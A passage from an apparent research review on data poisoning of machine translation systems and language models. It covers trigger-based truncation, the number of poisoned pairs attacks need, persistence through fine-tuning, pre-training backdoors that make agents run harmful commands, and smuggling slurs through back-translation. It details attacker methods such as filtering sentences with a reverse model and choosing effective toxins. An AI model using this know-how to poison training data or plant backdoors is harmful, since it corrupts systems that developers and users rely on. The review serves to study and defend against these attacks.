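Poisoned pairs can also teach a model to omit part of the input, which is called under-translation. In *Data Poisoning Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation to Truncate Translation*, Li, Hu and Luo (2024) put a symbol such as "#" near the end of a source sentence and cut off the translation at about the same relative point. After training, the symbol made the model end its translation early. The attack needs an inserted trigger, so it is closer to the "cf" backdoor of Kurita and colleagues than to the mistranslation of "help refugees". It also differs from the smuggling attack of Wang and colleagues, which exploits omissions that translation models already make.

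Li and colleagues trained Transformer and ConvS2S models to translate German into English and Mongolian into Chinese, with 0.1% of the training data poisoned. They put the symbol in the middle of the test sentences and counted the attack as successful when the output was only part of the normal translation. This happened more than 98% of the time, and the translations were about half their usual length. Without the symbol, the models lost no more than one BLEU point. Symbols that were rare in the training data worked better than common punctuation marks, much as rare toxins did for Xu and colleagues.

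The researchers explain the effect through translation entropy, which is high for a word with many plausible translations:

TE(w) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of the word's k-th possible translation. Models are more likely to skip words with high entropy, and Li and colleagues argue that the symbol raises the entropy of the words after it. Their experiments measured the length and wording of the output, which do not show whether the entropy changed. They also give a simpler explanation, that the model learns to treat the symbol as the end of the sentence. The model has to predict where a translation ends, just as it predicts each word, and the poisoned pairs train it to predict the end as soon as it reaches the symbol.

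## How many poisoned pairs suffice, and at which stage of training

The number of poisoned pairs an attack needs depends largely on how many clean pairs the training data contains for the same phrase. It also depends on whether the developer trains the model further after poisoning. Most of the evidence for translation comes from Xu and colleagues, who tested from 2 to 8,192 poisoned pairs. Studies of language models cover larger models and longer training, but their attacks differ from mistranslation in ways that change how many poisoned examples are needed.

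### Phrases without clean pairs

The attack is easiest when the phrase appears in the training data only in poisoned pairs. The talk transcripts contained no clean pairs for "help refugees", and the researchers removed those for "immigrants". With 16 poisoned pairs among about 197,000, the attack on "help refugees" succeeded more than 60% of the time. With 32, or 0.016% of the corpus, the attacks on both phrases succeeded at least 65% of the time, and with several thousand they almost always succeeded. The attack on "iced coffee" by Wallace and colleagues also needed only about 30 pairs.

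The first few poisoned pairs have little effect, then the success rate climbs steeply and levels off. The steep rise occurs between 2 and 16 pairs for "help refugees", and between 16 and 32 for "immigrants". Xu and colleagues report that, at the steepest point, doubling the number of pairs for "immigrants" multiplied the success rate by more than five. Since that rate was at least 65% with 32 pairs and cannot exceed 100%, it must have been between 11% and 17% with 16 pairs, far below the 60% for "help refugees".

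The researchers don't explain why the two phrases differ. One likely reason is that the system had already learned the German for "help" and "refugees" from other talks, so it only had to learn an exception for the combination. It had never seen the German words for "immigrants", several of which the attack covered, so it had to learn new vocabulary as well as a false translation from the same 16 pairs.

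Xu and colleagues compare these phrases to misspelt words, new topics such as COVID-19, and politicians who are just becoming known. Attacking such names takes few planted pairs, even allowing for losses during mining. If about a third of the pairs reach the corpus, as in the experiment with altered news pages, an attacker would have to plant roughly 45 to get 16 in.

Besides the number of passes over the data, these small numbers depend on the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model's parameters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports experiments in which researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German whenever a question ended with an inserted trigger. They needed 20 poisoned examples to exceed an 80% success rate at the highest learning rate they tried, and 90 at a sixteenth of that learning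 rate.

### When clean and poisoned pairs collide

Most phrases worth attacking already have correct translations in the corpus. To measure how these affect the attack, Xu and colleagues added 16, 128 or 1,024 clean pairs to the transcripts along with the poison. With 16 clean pairs for "immigrants", the attack needed about twice as many poisoned pairs to reach a success rate of 80%. The attack almost always failed when clean pairs greatly outnumbered poisoned ones, and almost always succeeded when the reverse was true.

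Xu and colleagues tested equal numbers of poisoned and clean pairs for a phrase, with 16, 128 and 1,024 of each, and the success rate rose with each increase. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the false translation a probability of one half in all three cases. The researchers conclude that the absolute counts matter more than the ratio. Their results show that the counts matter, but the claim that they matter more is hard to justify, because adding clean pairs to a fixed number of poisoned ones made the attack less successful in the same experiment.

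When the numbers of clean and poisoned pairs are equal, the attack probably succeeds more often as both grow because the system learns the word better. Sixteen pairs of each kind may be too few for it to produce "immigrants" reliably, and the researchers counted only the exact phrase "illegal immigrants" as a success. If the system chose another word, the output contained neither "immigrants" nor "illegal immigrants". With 1,024 pairs of each kind, it had enough examples to learn both translations, so more of its output contained one or the other.

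Only clean pairs that contain the target phrase compete with the poisoned pairs. Other clean text is unlikely to weaken the attack and may even strengthen it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to name birds. The poisoned examples gave a user called Michael 19th-century bird names no longer in use, while the clean examples gave users with other names current ones. With 600 poisoned examples alone, at most 10% of the models' answers to general questions from Michael sounded as if they came from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised the figure to 71.9% in one model and 77.3% in another, while answers to other users hardly changed.

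Clarke and colleagues propose that a model trained only on the poison can't learn whether the old-fashioned manner goes with Michael or with the task of naming birds. In their account, the clean examples separate the two by showing the same task without Michael. But clean text could not make up for too little poison. With 100 poisoned examples in a training set of the same total size, the rate was only 7.7%.

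In a translation corpus, the many pairs without the target phrase may help the attack in the same way, by showing the model where the false word does not belong. This is only an analogy, because Clarke and colleagues measured how a habit spread to unrelated questions, whereas a poisoned pair shows the model the exact output the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues never trained a system without a large body of ordinary text, so we can't tell from their results whether that text helped or hindered the poison. Clarke and colleagues' experiment is still a good reason to distrust the common practice of describing an attack by the percentage of the corpus it poisons, since adding clean text lowered that percentage but made the attack stronger.

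### A production-scale system

To test the attack at a realistic scale, Xu and colleagues retrained the German-to-English system that won the 2019 WMT competition. Its training corpus had 29.6 million pairs, about 150 times as many as the talk transcripts. The attack again added "illegal" to "immigrants", this time with 6,356 clean pairs for the phrase in the training data. The table shows the attack success rate by dose of poisoned pairs, with the dose expressed in two ways.

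| Poisoned pairs | Share of the whole corpus | Share of the clean and poisoned pairs for "immigrants" | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.0017% | 7.5% | 0.9% |
| 1,024 | 0.0035% | 13.9% | 15.6% |
| 2,048 | 0.0069% | 24.4% | 53.0% |
| 4,096 | 0.014% | 39.2% | 87.3% |
| 8,192 | 0.028% | 56.3% | 96.4% |

BLEU barely changed at any dose. The largest margin of error the researchers give for the success rates is 3.7 percentage points.

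The study's abstract describes this result as a success rate above 50% with as little as 0.006% of the data poisoned, which apparently refers to the row with 2,048 pairs. The percentage is accurate enough, but it makes the contrary evidence look much larger than it was. Nearly all of the 29.6 million pairs have nothing to do with immigrants, so they provide no evidence about how to translate the word. Of the pairs that do provide evidence, almost a quarter were poisoned.

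Percentages of the corpus also make very different attacks look alike. The 16 poisoned pairs for "help refugees" were 0.008% of the transcripts and succeeded about 60% of the time. In the large corpus, a similar percentage, 0.0069%, succeeded 53% of the time, but it amounted to 2,048 pairs, 128 times as many. The second attack needed more largely because it had to compete with thousands of clean pairs. Adding another 30 million pairs about cooking and football to the large corpus would have halved the percentage without making the poison any less common among sentences about immigrants.

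Other statements in the study do not match its table. The introduction gives the budget for this experiment as 0.1%, which would be nearly 30,000 pairs, more than three times the largest dose tested. The text reports a success rate above 90% with 4,096 poisoned pairs, but the table gives 87.3%. The text also describes 4,096 as close to the number of clean pairs, although it is less than two thirds of that number, 6,356. These discrepancies do not change the main finding, but anyone citing the experiment should take the numbers from the table.

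The experimental setup probably made the attack easier than it would be in practice. The corpus originally contained 9,868 clean pairs for "immigrants", but Xu and colleagues removed 3,512 of them because they also appeared among the sentences set aside for making poison and for testing. Leaving test sentences in the training data would have spoilt the experiment, but a real attacker would face all 9,868 pairs. If success depends on the poison's share of the pairs for "immigrants", a success rate of about 50% would take some 3,200 poisoned pairs instead of 2,048.

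The researchers also left out back-translation, which the original system used. They argue that this makes little difference because developers usually give back-translated pairs less weight than genuine ones. But that argument concerns the overall size of the corpus, while collisions depend on how often the phrase occurs. News text often mentions immigrants, so back-translating it would probably add many more clean pairs for the attacker to outweigh, unless the attacker had poisoned that text too.

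### Why success rises faster than the poison's share

If the system had picked translations at random in proportion to their frequency in its training data, it would have produced "illegal immigrants" about 24% of the time with 2,048 poisoned pairs and about 39% with 4,096. The actual rates were 53% and 87%. With the fewest poisoned pairs, the expected rate was 7.5%, but the actual rate was below 1%. Xu and colleagues do not make this comparison, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

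Translation systems pick the most probable translation, so a word with a probability of 0.4 may never appear if the alternative always has 0.6. If "illegal" had the same probability in every sentence, the success rate would jump from 0% to 100% as soon as that probability passed one half. But some contexts suit the false translation better than others, so the success rate rises steeply rather than all at once. This partly explains both the near-total failure at 512 pairs and the rapid rise after it.

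The poison's share alone does not explain where the rise happens. Suppose that the probability of "illegal" averages 24.4% over the test sentences, equal to the poison's share, and that "illegal" has to reach 50% to win. It could then win in at most 48.8% of the sentences, since 48.8% of them at exactly 50% and the rest at zero would average 24.4%. The observed rate was 53.0%. With 4,096 pairs, the limit by the same calculation is 78.4%, and the observed rate was 87.3%. Either the average probability on the test sentences was higher than the poison's share, or "illegal" needed less than 50% to win.

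The poisoned pairs and the test sentences came from the same pool of 15,000 sentence pairs, so the test sentences probably resembled the poisoned pairs more than the clean ones. Removing the 3,512 clean pairs that overlapped with this pool would have made the remaining clean pairs even less similar to the test sentences. An attacker who can't predict what users will translate might therefore get worse results than those in the table.

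The false word could also be chosen with less than half of the probability if several correct translations split the rest. German words for immigrants can become "immigrants", "migrants" or "newcomers" in English, while every poisoned pair has "illegal immigrants". If "immigrants" had 35%, "migrants" 25% and "illegal" 40%, the search would favour "illegal" although the correct translations had 60% in total. "Illegal immigrants" is also a common English phrase that must occur many times in a corpus of this size, so the system needed little extra training to put the two words together. A less common phrase might need more poisoned pairs.

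Models may also learn consistent errors better than their frequency suggests. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes language models trained on problems that each appeared twice, once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one. A model that matched these frequencies would give the correct answer half of the probability. The correct answer's share fell from 5 points above one half to 7 points below it when the wrong answers followed a pattern that the models could learn. A poisoned phrase is a perfectly consistent error, so a similar effect may help the attacker, but a shift of this size would explain only a small part of the difference between 24% and 53%.

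### Poison before and during fine-tuning

All of these experiments trained a system once, from scratch. If developers pre-train a model and then fine-tune it, an attacker has two chances to poison the data, and in translation the fine-tuning stage is a much better target.

Xu and colleagues first poisoned only the pre-training data. They pre-trained systems on the talk transcripts with between 2 and 8,192 poisoned pairs for "immigrants". They then fine-tuned the systems on about 361,000 pairs of news commentary, to which they added between 2 and 1,024 clean pairs for the same term. After fine-tuning, the systems produced "illegal immigrants" in at most 3% of the test sentences, and in most settings almost never.

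That 3% is an average over all 13 doses of poison, including doses of 2, 4 and 8 pairs that would have achieved little even without fine-tuning. A success rate of 39% at one dose and zero at the other 12 would give the same average. The result shows that pre-training poison generally failed, but it is weaker evidence about the largest doses, which developers should worry about most.

The attack failed partly because of competition from clean pairs, but also because fine-tuning erased the word "immigrants" along with the false translation. When the fine-tuning data contained only two or four clean pairs, the systems could no longer produce the word at all. With eight, they began to produce it again, and the false translation occasionally returned too, which is where the 3% occurred. With 16 or more, the correct translation took over. For a rare name, then, fine-tuning might remove the attacker's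 translation without leaving a correct one in its place.

The fine-tuning corpus in this experiment was also nearly twice as large as the pre-training corpus, whereas developers normally pre-train on far more text than they use for fine-tuning. A shorter round of fine-tuning would change the model less and might leave more of the poison in place. Kurita and colleagues built a "cf" backdoor that survived fine-tuning in text classifiers, but they could adjust the model's parameters directly and optimised them to withstand the later training. An attacker who only publishes web pages cannot do this.

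In the reverse experiment, the pre-training data was clean and included 128, 1,024 or 8,192 clean pairs for "immigrants", while the poison was in the fine-tuning data. For comparison, Xu and colleagues trained other systems from scratch on the news commentary, with the same clean and poisoned pairs mixed together. The attack succeeded more often against the fine-tuned systems. Clean pairs evidently protect a phrase better when they are in the same training stage as the poison than when they come in an earlier one.

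The same thing happened with the WMT system. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the developers' released version on the talk transcripts with 32 poisoned pairs added, and it then produced "illegal immigrants" in nearly 80% of test sentences. When they trained the system from scratch, even 2,048 poisoned pairs had achieved only 53%. The released system had presumably seen thousands of correct translations of "immigrants" during its original training, but only collisions in the last stage mattered, and the transcripts used in that stage contained at most 33 correct translations.

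Developers usually choose fine-tuning data more carefully than pre-training data, which makes it harder for an attacker to poison. But it can still include web text, as TranslateGemma's does. If the results for "immigrants" carry over to other systems, an attacker who got 32 pairs into a fine-tuning set could do more damage than one who got a thousand into the pre-training data.

### Constant counts in language models

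Research on language models seems at first to contradict the finding that a larger corpus takes more poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes attacks on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, pre-trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which an artificial string was followed by gibberish. An attack succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish whenever it encountered the string. With 250 documents the attack worked at every model size, and with 100 it failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

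Fine-tuning gave similar results. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to switch into German more than 80% of the time, whether the researchers used 1,000 training examples or 100,000. They also fitted a formula to their experiments on another model, Llama 3.1, which they had trained to comply with harmful requests when an inserted trigger was present. If β is the number of poisoned examples and n the size of the training set, the success rate is approximately

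0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000, and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could also fit their data, but it is clear from the experiments that the number needed depends only weakly on n.

Collisions with clean data explain the apparent contradiction. The inserted triggers were artificial strings that never occurred in the clean data, so no clean examples competed with the poisoned ones, whatever the size of the corpus. "Immigrants" is an ordinary word, and a larger crawl brings more clean pairs that contain it. The transcripts had 33 in 197,000 pairs (0.017%), and the WMT corpus had 9,868 in 29.6 million (0.033%). An attacker targeting a phrase like this has to increase the number of poisoned pairs to keep pace with the growth of the corpus.

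A name that hardly anyone has written about falls between these two cases. It occurs naturally, as "immigrants" does, but appears in almost no clean pairs. The language-model results suggest that a few dozen poisoned pairs might be enough even in a corpus of tens of millions, since there would be few clean pairs to counteract them. Xu and colleagues did not test this, because "immigrants" was the only target phrase in their production-scale experiments. This is the most important missing measurement, since new and obscure names would be the easiest for an attacker to target.

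Even then, the figure of 250 would not carry over directly. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total, which is far more text than 250 sentence pairs contain. Producing gibberish after a strange string is also a different task from changing one word in an otherwise correct translation. But the required number may still stay roughly the same as unrelated clean text is added, as it did with those documents.

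### Poison that survives later training

Language-model studies also differ from the translation results on whether pre-training poison survives later clean training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pre-trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots by training them on clean data, first on example answers and then on people's preferences between answers. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards.

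One of these three attacks resembles mistranslation most closely because it needs no inserted trigger. The poison consisted of conversations in which the assistant always preferred one product to its competitor, such as HP printers to Epson, or answered a factual comparison falsely, for example by saying that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. Anyone who asked an ordinary question on the subject could get the attacker's answer. After the clean training, the models still leaned towards the attacker's answers on questions that had not been in the poison.

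This result is less alarming than a success rate would be, because Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, and a model can rate a false answer as more probable without ever giving it. The dose was also large, at 100 million tokens (0.1% of 100 billion). Of the smaller doses they tried, 0.001% was enough only for an attack that made the model produce gibberish after an inserted trigger. The smallest dose that would leave a lasting false belief is still unknown. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tested the same kind of product preference at doses down to 0.001%, and its larger models lost most of the effect in later training.

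*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that poison can persist. The researchers studied agents, which are language models that carry out commands on a computer, and poisoned the pre-training data so that the finished agent would run a harmful command when it encountered a trigger. They tested two triggers, a file path containing "anthropic", which can appear in a user's request without tampering, and an inserted string of unusual characters. They poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, then trained the models in three further stages on clean data.

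The agent with 4 billion parameters ran the harmful command for 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary file path, and for 10.5% of those with the inserted trigger of unusual characters. The three later training stages hardly reduced the rate for the file path, which was 92.0% after the first of them. These rates are not comparable with those for translation, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the command, whereas a translation system normally gives each user one translation. The two signals also differed in position, since the file path was part of the user's request and the unusual characters were in a block of text added to it. Still, the result shows that a backdoor with an ordinary signal can survive later training.

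Larger models were more vulnerable in this study. The success rate with the ordinary file path was 13.1% at 600 million parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The propaganda study found the opposite trend for product preferences, so translation researchers can't assume that either trend applies to their systems.

Much of the disagreement about persistence comes from differences in what the later training contains. The one attack by Zhang and colleagues that did not survive was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, and their later training included safe answers to such requests. Similarly, in the study of near-constant counts, about 100 examples of German questions answered in English brought the German-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%, because they trained the model against the attacker's behaviour. Clean pairs for "immigrants" did the same in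 the fine-tuning by Xu and colleagues. By contrast, general conversations seldom compare printers, and clean examples of computer commands would rarely contradict a rule about one company's file paths.

The amount of later training also matters. In some experiments on Llama 3.1, the researchers put all the poisoned examples first and followed them with harmless examples unrelated to the backdoor. After 100,000 of these, the attack's success rate was close to zero. Xu and colleagues' large fine-tuning corpus may have worked the same way, since it erased even the attack on the word "immigrants".

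In translation systems built on language models, fine-tuning is thus likely to undo the effect of poisoned pre-training on common phrases, because the translation data used for it will contain those phrases with correct translations. The same data may never mention a minor official or a small company, so a false claim the model learned about one could survive if the fine-tuning is short. None of these studies tested whether a false claim learned from ordinary text in pre-training would cause a false translation.

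## Poisoning monolingual text through back-translation

An attacker who poisons parallel text has to plant both halves of each sentence pair, the ordinary German and the false English. With monolingual text, the attacker publishes only the English sentence, and a developer collects it and translates it into German with their own software. The sentence needs no matching page in another language, so it avoids the bitext mining that lost about two thirds of the poisoned pairs in the test with altered news pages. Wang and colleagues consider this attack much more feasible than poisoning parallel text. It also requires more care, because the attacker no longer decides what the German says.

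### How a faithful translation disarms the poison

One of their examples is a sentence in which Albert Einstein says that God does not play dice. The attacker inserts "reprobate" before his name and publishes the result. The developer of a German-to-English system collects the sentence and back-translates it with a reverse model, which translates English into German. If the reverse model translates accurately, the German also insults Einstein, perhaps with the adjective "ruchlos". The resulting training pair is a correct translation, and it teaches the system to translate German insults to Einstein into English ones. A user who later translates a neutral German sentence about him still gets a neutral English one.

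If the reverse model instead skips "reprobate", the German mentions only the famous physicist Albert Einstein, while the English still has the slur. The result is a poisoned pair of the addition type, just like one an attacker had written in both languages. No German word corresponds to "reprobate", so the system learns to associate it with the best remaining predictor, the name.

The attack depends on under-translation by the reverse model. Wang and colleagues easily found examples of this in two commercial translation services. They gave each service an English sentence that called Einstein a reprobate just after mentioning his Nobel Prize, and asked for translations into German, French and Chinese. Five of the six translations left out the insult. The sixth, in French, attached it to the wrong noun and said Einstein had won a "Nobel Prize of reprobation".

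The researchers suspect that the services had memorised "Nobel Prize" and "Albert Einstein" as whole phrases and tended to ignore whatever came between them. They also saw more under-translation in Transformers than in simpler recurrent networks, which they link to overfitting. The five-out-of-six figure comes from a single sentence chosen as an illustration, so it is not an omission rate.

### Injection and smuggling

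Wang and colleagues tested two attacks. In the simpler one, injection, the attacker adds the toxin to real English sentences about the target but does nothing to make the reverse model drop it in translation. Most of these sentences keep the toxin when translated, but they can still do some harm.

Injection mainly raises the probability of the toxin given the English name, and does little to raise it given the German name. The decoder, which also relies on its own earlier output, learns to associate "reprobate" with "Albert Einstein" in English. With enough repetition, this association can outweigh the absence of any insult in the German. Wang and colleagues compare this to older statistical systems, which used monolingual text to make the output more fluent.

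In the other attack, smuggling, the attacker runs the altered sentences through a reverse model first and keeps only those that lose the toxin. A sentence has to meet three conditions:

1. The German contains no translation of the toxin, according to a dictionary.
2. The German still contains the target. If the reverse model mistranslated the name as well, the pair would teach the system nothing about it.
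3. A word-alignment program, which estimates which words in two sentences correspond, links the toxin either to nothing in the German or only to the name. This catches translations that are missing from the dictionary.

The last condition is strict. A sentence fails it if the reverse model replaces the toxin with an unrelated German word, even though the pair might still mislead the system.

Only about 2% of sentences passed the test when the researchers tried to make the system call the earth flat, so finding 1,024 usable sentences would have taken some 51,000 candidates. There may not be that many sentences about a person or a small organisation. Wang and colleagues needed fewer real sentences because an omission depends mostly on the words near the toxin. If a sentence loses its toxin in translation, another sentence with the same opening usually does too. They had a language model write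 new endings for such openings, then applied the test again. The attack needed far fewer real sentences this way and worked about as well. Repeating the test at the end helped slightly when the number of poisoned sentences was small.

### Results on a small corpus

For the main comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a Transformer on about 200,000 German-English pairs from talks and an equal number of back-translated English news sentences. They added 1,024 poisoned sentences in which the toxin came directly before the target. They took the test sentences from WikiMatrix and counted a translation as a success if it contained the toxin anywhere.

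| Toxin and target | Clean mentions of the target | Injected sentences that lost the toxin | Success of injection | Success of smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dopey" Albert Einstein | 21 | 6.8% | 68.8% | 50.4% |
| "madman" Van Gogh | 14 | 19.4% | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| "wholesome" cigarette | 77 | 1.7% | 55.6% | 53.5% |
| "flat" earth | 342 | 3.1% | 2.6% | 40.1% |

Overall translation quality was similar in all eight experiments, with BLEU scores between 22.7 and 23.7. A system trained on the talks alone scored 18.9, so a developer who gave up back-translation would lose 3.8 to 4.8 points.

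Smuggling clearly outperformed injection only for "flat earth". The two methods differed by about one of the 88 test sentences for Van Gogh and about five of 220 for "cigarette". For Einstein, injection was ahead by about 26 of 139 sentences. Wang and colleagues write that smuggling is more effective at every number of poisoned sentences, but this is true only of the "flat earth" attack, not the Einstein one.

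One possible reason for the Einstein result is that the smuggled sentences are less varied. Injected sentences come from ordinary web text and mention the name in many contexts, while smuggled ones are built from a limited set of openings. A system could learn to produce "dopey" in those contexts without also producing it when translating an encyclopedia's sentences about Einstein. However, smuggling did not have this problem with Van Gogh, so the explanation is uncertain.

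It is more surprising that injection worked at all. Only 1.7% of the "wholesome cigarette" sentences, about 17 out of 1,024, lost their toxin, yet the attack succeeded more than half the time. The decoder's tendency to put the two words together probably explains part of this. The reverse model's small vocabulary may explain more. "Wholesome" appeared only once in the talks it was trained on, and "dopey" and "madman" never appeared, so the model was unlikely to translate these words correctly. It may well have put a different wrong word in the German each time, leaving the name as the only reliable clue to the toxin. Such sentences would fail the strict alignment condition but still work as poison. Wang and colleagues did not examine this.

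"Flat earth" is harder on both counts. The talks contained "flat" 195 times, enough for a reverse model to translate it properly, and the clean training data mentioned the earth 342 times without the toxin. The researchers attribute injection's failure to how often the two words appear, since the attacker has to override many correct examples. Smuggling avoids the problem of faithful back-translation but not collisions with clean text. Even with three poisoned sentences for every clean mention of the earth, it succeeded only 40.1% of the time.

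Injection soon stops working with fewer poisoned sentences. At 64 sentences, its success rate was below 10% for every target, while smuggling still had some success even with "flat earth". An attacker who cannot control the German needs more sentences, whereas Xu and colleagues needed only 32 poisoned pairs in parallel text for a success rate of at least 65%. The two studies used different target phrases. The way they counted successes does not explain the gap, because Wang and colleagues counted more generously.

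### Position, wording and memorisation

Injection also worked better when the toxin came directly after the name than when it came before. The decoder writes from left to right, so a toxin after the name always follows the same words, "Albert Einstein", while a toxin before the name follows whatever came earlier in the sentence, which is harder to learn from. But putting the toxin after the name can produce bad English, such as "Albert Einstein reprobate said", which could attract attention. Wang and colleagues also constructed a longer toxin, "disgraced German academic", which reads naturally after the name when set off by a comma.

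To compare toxins, they tested 12 words, injecting 128 sentences about Einstein for each. The attack worked better for words that the reverse model dropped more often and for words with high translation entropy, the property Li and colleagues later used to explain their truncation attack. "Vile" was the most effective, followed by "reprobate", "nasty" and "stupid". "Noble" and "gracious" both did better than "clown", so hostility was not the deciding factor.

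The least effective word was "dopey", which the researchers used in their other Einstein experiments. The 68.8% in the table and the results on the larger corpus may therefore understate what an attacker could achieve with a better word. But the ranking comes from injection alone. The choice of word should matter less for smuggling, which keeps only sentences in which the reverse model dropped the toxin.

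Wang and colleagues also looked at attention weights, which indicate how strongly the network draws on each part of the source sentence when it produces a word. They used a German sentence about Einstein visiting a laboratory in 1923, and the poisoned systems included the word "dopey" in their translations. A system trained on the small corpus with 64 smuggled sentences drew heavily on Einstein's name in the German sentence when it produced "dopey", as if the word were part of the name's translation. A system trained on a much larger corpus with 1,024 smuggled sentences did the same.

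With 1,024 sentences in the small corpus, by contrast, only the first piece of the phrase "dopey Albert Einstein" attended to the name, and the rest attended to punctuation or the end-of-sentence marker. The researchers take this as evidence that the system had memorised the phrase and was generating it without using the German. That would fit the stronger effect of toxins placed after the name, since a decoder generating a memorised phrase depends on its own previous words. But this evidence comes from a single sentence, and attention weights are only a rough guide to why a network produces a word.

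### A larger corpus and a borrowed reverse model

The two attacks differ much more on a large corpus. Wang and colleagues trained a system on 5 million parallel pairs and 5 million back-translated news sentences, and again targeted Einstein with the word "dopey". Injecting 1,024 sentences succeeded only 0.7% of the time. Smuggling began to have a noticeable effect at 256 sentences, and the researchers describe it as highly effective. The poisoned system's BLEU score was 33.5, compared with 33.1 for a clean one.

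Collisions probably account for much of injection's failure. Einstein appeared without the toxin 21 times in the small corpus and 724 times in the large one. If about 7% of the injected sentences lost their toxin in back-translation, as in the small experiment, only about 70 formed poisoned pairs, less than a tenth of the number of clean mentions. The real number may have been even lower, because the reverse model had trained on 25 times as many parallel pairs as in the small experiment and was better. With smuggling, nearly all 1,024 sentences formed poisoned pairs.

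The study's abstract says that poisoning 0.02% of the training set is enough. That figure comes from dividing about 1,000 poisoned sentences by the 5 million on one side of the corpus. The system learned from 10 million pairs, so the poison was closer to 0.01% of the whole training set. As with "immigrants", the poison's share of the sentences that mention the target is a more useful measure. For Einstein, 1,024 poisoned sentences made up 59% of the sentences that mentioned him, and 256 would have made up 26%.

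An attacker will not usually have the developer's reverse model, so Wang and colleagues also selected sentences with two other models. Sentences selected with Google Translate worked nearly as well as those selected with the victim's own model. Sentences selected with a weaker model, trained on the small corpus of talks, were less effective. The researchers do not explain the difference, but a plausible explanation is that a weak model drops words for many reasons, including never having seen them, and a better model will often translate the same words correctly. If a strong model drops the toxin, the sentence is probably confusing, and other models are likely to make the same mistake.

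This result makes the attack much more realistic, since anyone can use a commercial translator. But it comes from only one toxin, one name and one language pair, and from Google Translate as it was in 2021.

### Where developers still use back-translation

Large language models now generate much of the synthetic data for translation, which affects the attack in two ways. They may drop fewer words than the reverse models of 2021. They have also made forward translation practical, in which the collected text is the source and the machine writes the target. An attacker who plants text then writes only the source sentences, not the translations the new system learns to produce.

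*TranslateGemma Technical Report* describes an example of forward translation. Gemini generated 128 translations of each selected web passage, and Google's researchers kept the one that an automatic quality measure rated best. If a planted page calls Einstein a reprobate, the insult ends up on the source side, so the system learns nothing false from a faithful translation. If the translation omitted the insult, the system would learn to leave out insults that the author wrote, which is of little use to someone trying to slander Einstein. The planted sentence would also have to be selected, and the researchers aimed for at most 10,000 examples per language pair out of a million candidate passages.

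Back-translation remains common, especially for languages with little parallel text. Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor*, compared synthetic training data made by translating from and into Romansh, a Swiss minority language with six written varieties. Language models understand these varieties fairly well but confuse them when writing. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate authentic Romansh text into German, then fine-tuned a translation model on the resulting pairs. This model scored 42.5 BLEU on average when translating German into Romansh. A model trained on Gemini's Romansh translations of similar German text scored 26.6, and one without synthetic data scored 29.2.

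The 140 million tokens of Romansh text came mostly from web corpora, news and schoolbooks, and were about six times as large as the parallel data. The paper also links to a production system hosted by Lia Rumantscha, a Romansh language organisation, so the work has a practical use. Training used every pair in both directions. If Gemini dropped an insult when translating a Romansh sentence into German, that pair could teach the model to delete the insult when translating into German and to add it when translating into Romansh.

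Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026), in *Back-Translation Still Matters*, reached a similar conclusion with small language models. They started from 1,000 parallel pairs and 40,000 monolingual sentences in each language. For translation into Odia and Swahili, back-translation beat continued pre-training on the same sentences by 7.7 to 16.4 points on an automatic quality scale, when tested on text like the training data. They credit the human-written targets, because the model's own errors enter training only as input. When they instead trained a model on its own translations into Odia, 99% of its output contained no Odia script.

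Their reverse model is the model being trained, which translates each batch during training. An attacker therefore can't test sentences on it in advance and would have to test them on another model and rely on the results transferring. But a model that is still learning a language probably drops or garbles many words, so plain injection might work better than it did on the large German corpus.

Larger projects use various reverse models. *DIETA* used conventional translation models for news text and GemmaX2, a translation model built on a language model, for 208.5 million sentences from the web corpus FineWeb. Alastruey and colleagues used NLLB, an older multilingual translation model, for the languages it supports, and their own version of the language model Llama 3, which they did not limit to those languages. They drew at most 50,000 documents per language at random from their crawl. In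 a major language, this cap would leave out most planted pages. A small language may have fewer than 50,000 documents, in which case the cap excludes nothing.

Their experiments also suggest how much influence this text can have. For most groups of languages, translation kept improving as they raised the share of back-translated data from 5% to 75% of the tokens. For the languages with the fewest resources, a share of 10% to 20% worked best. Even at that share, a planted phrase could still dominate if it is rare in the parallel data.

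Some developers avoid collected text. *TopXGen* (2025) uses a language model to write varied text in the low-resource language, then back-translates that text instead of crawled sentences. No outsider writes the target side, so an attacker cannot directly use injection or smuggling. The system still depends on what the language model has learned.

### Whether language models still drop words

Neither Wang and colleagues nor the later study *Backdoor Attack on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) tested translators built on today's decoder-only language models. The best available evidence is how often such models leave out parts of the source text in ordinary use, and those results vary widely.

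Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports that 21.2% of its previous translation model's outputs contained omissions or additions in a test on 5,000 samples of real-world text. The new model reduced that share by 74%, to about 5.5%. Tencent used other language models to find the errors, and the figures combine omissions and additions. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) tested eight language models on a classic Chinese novel. Under-translation was below 7% for every model, and outright omission was below 5.4%.

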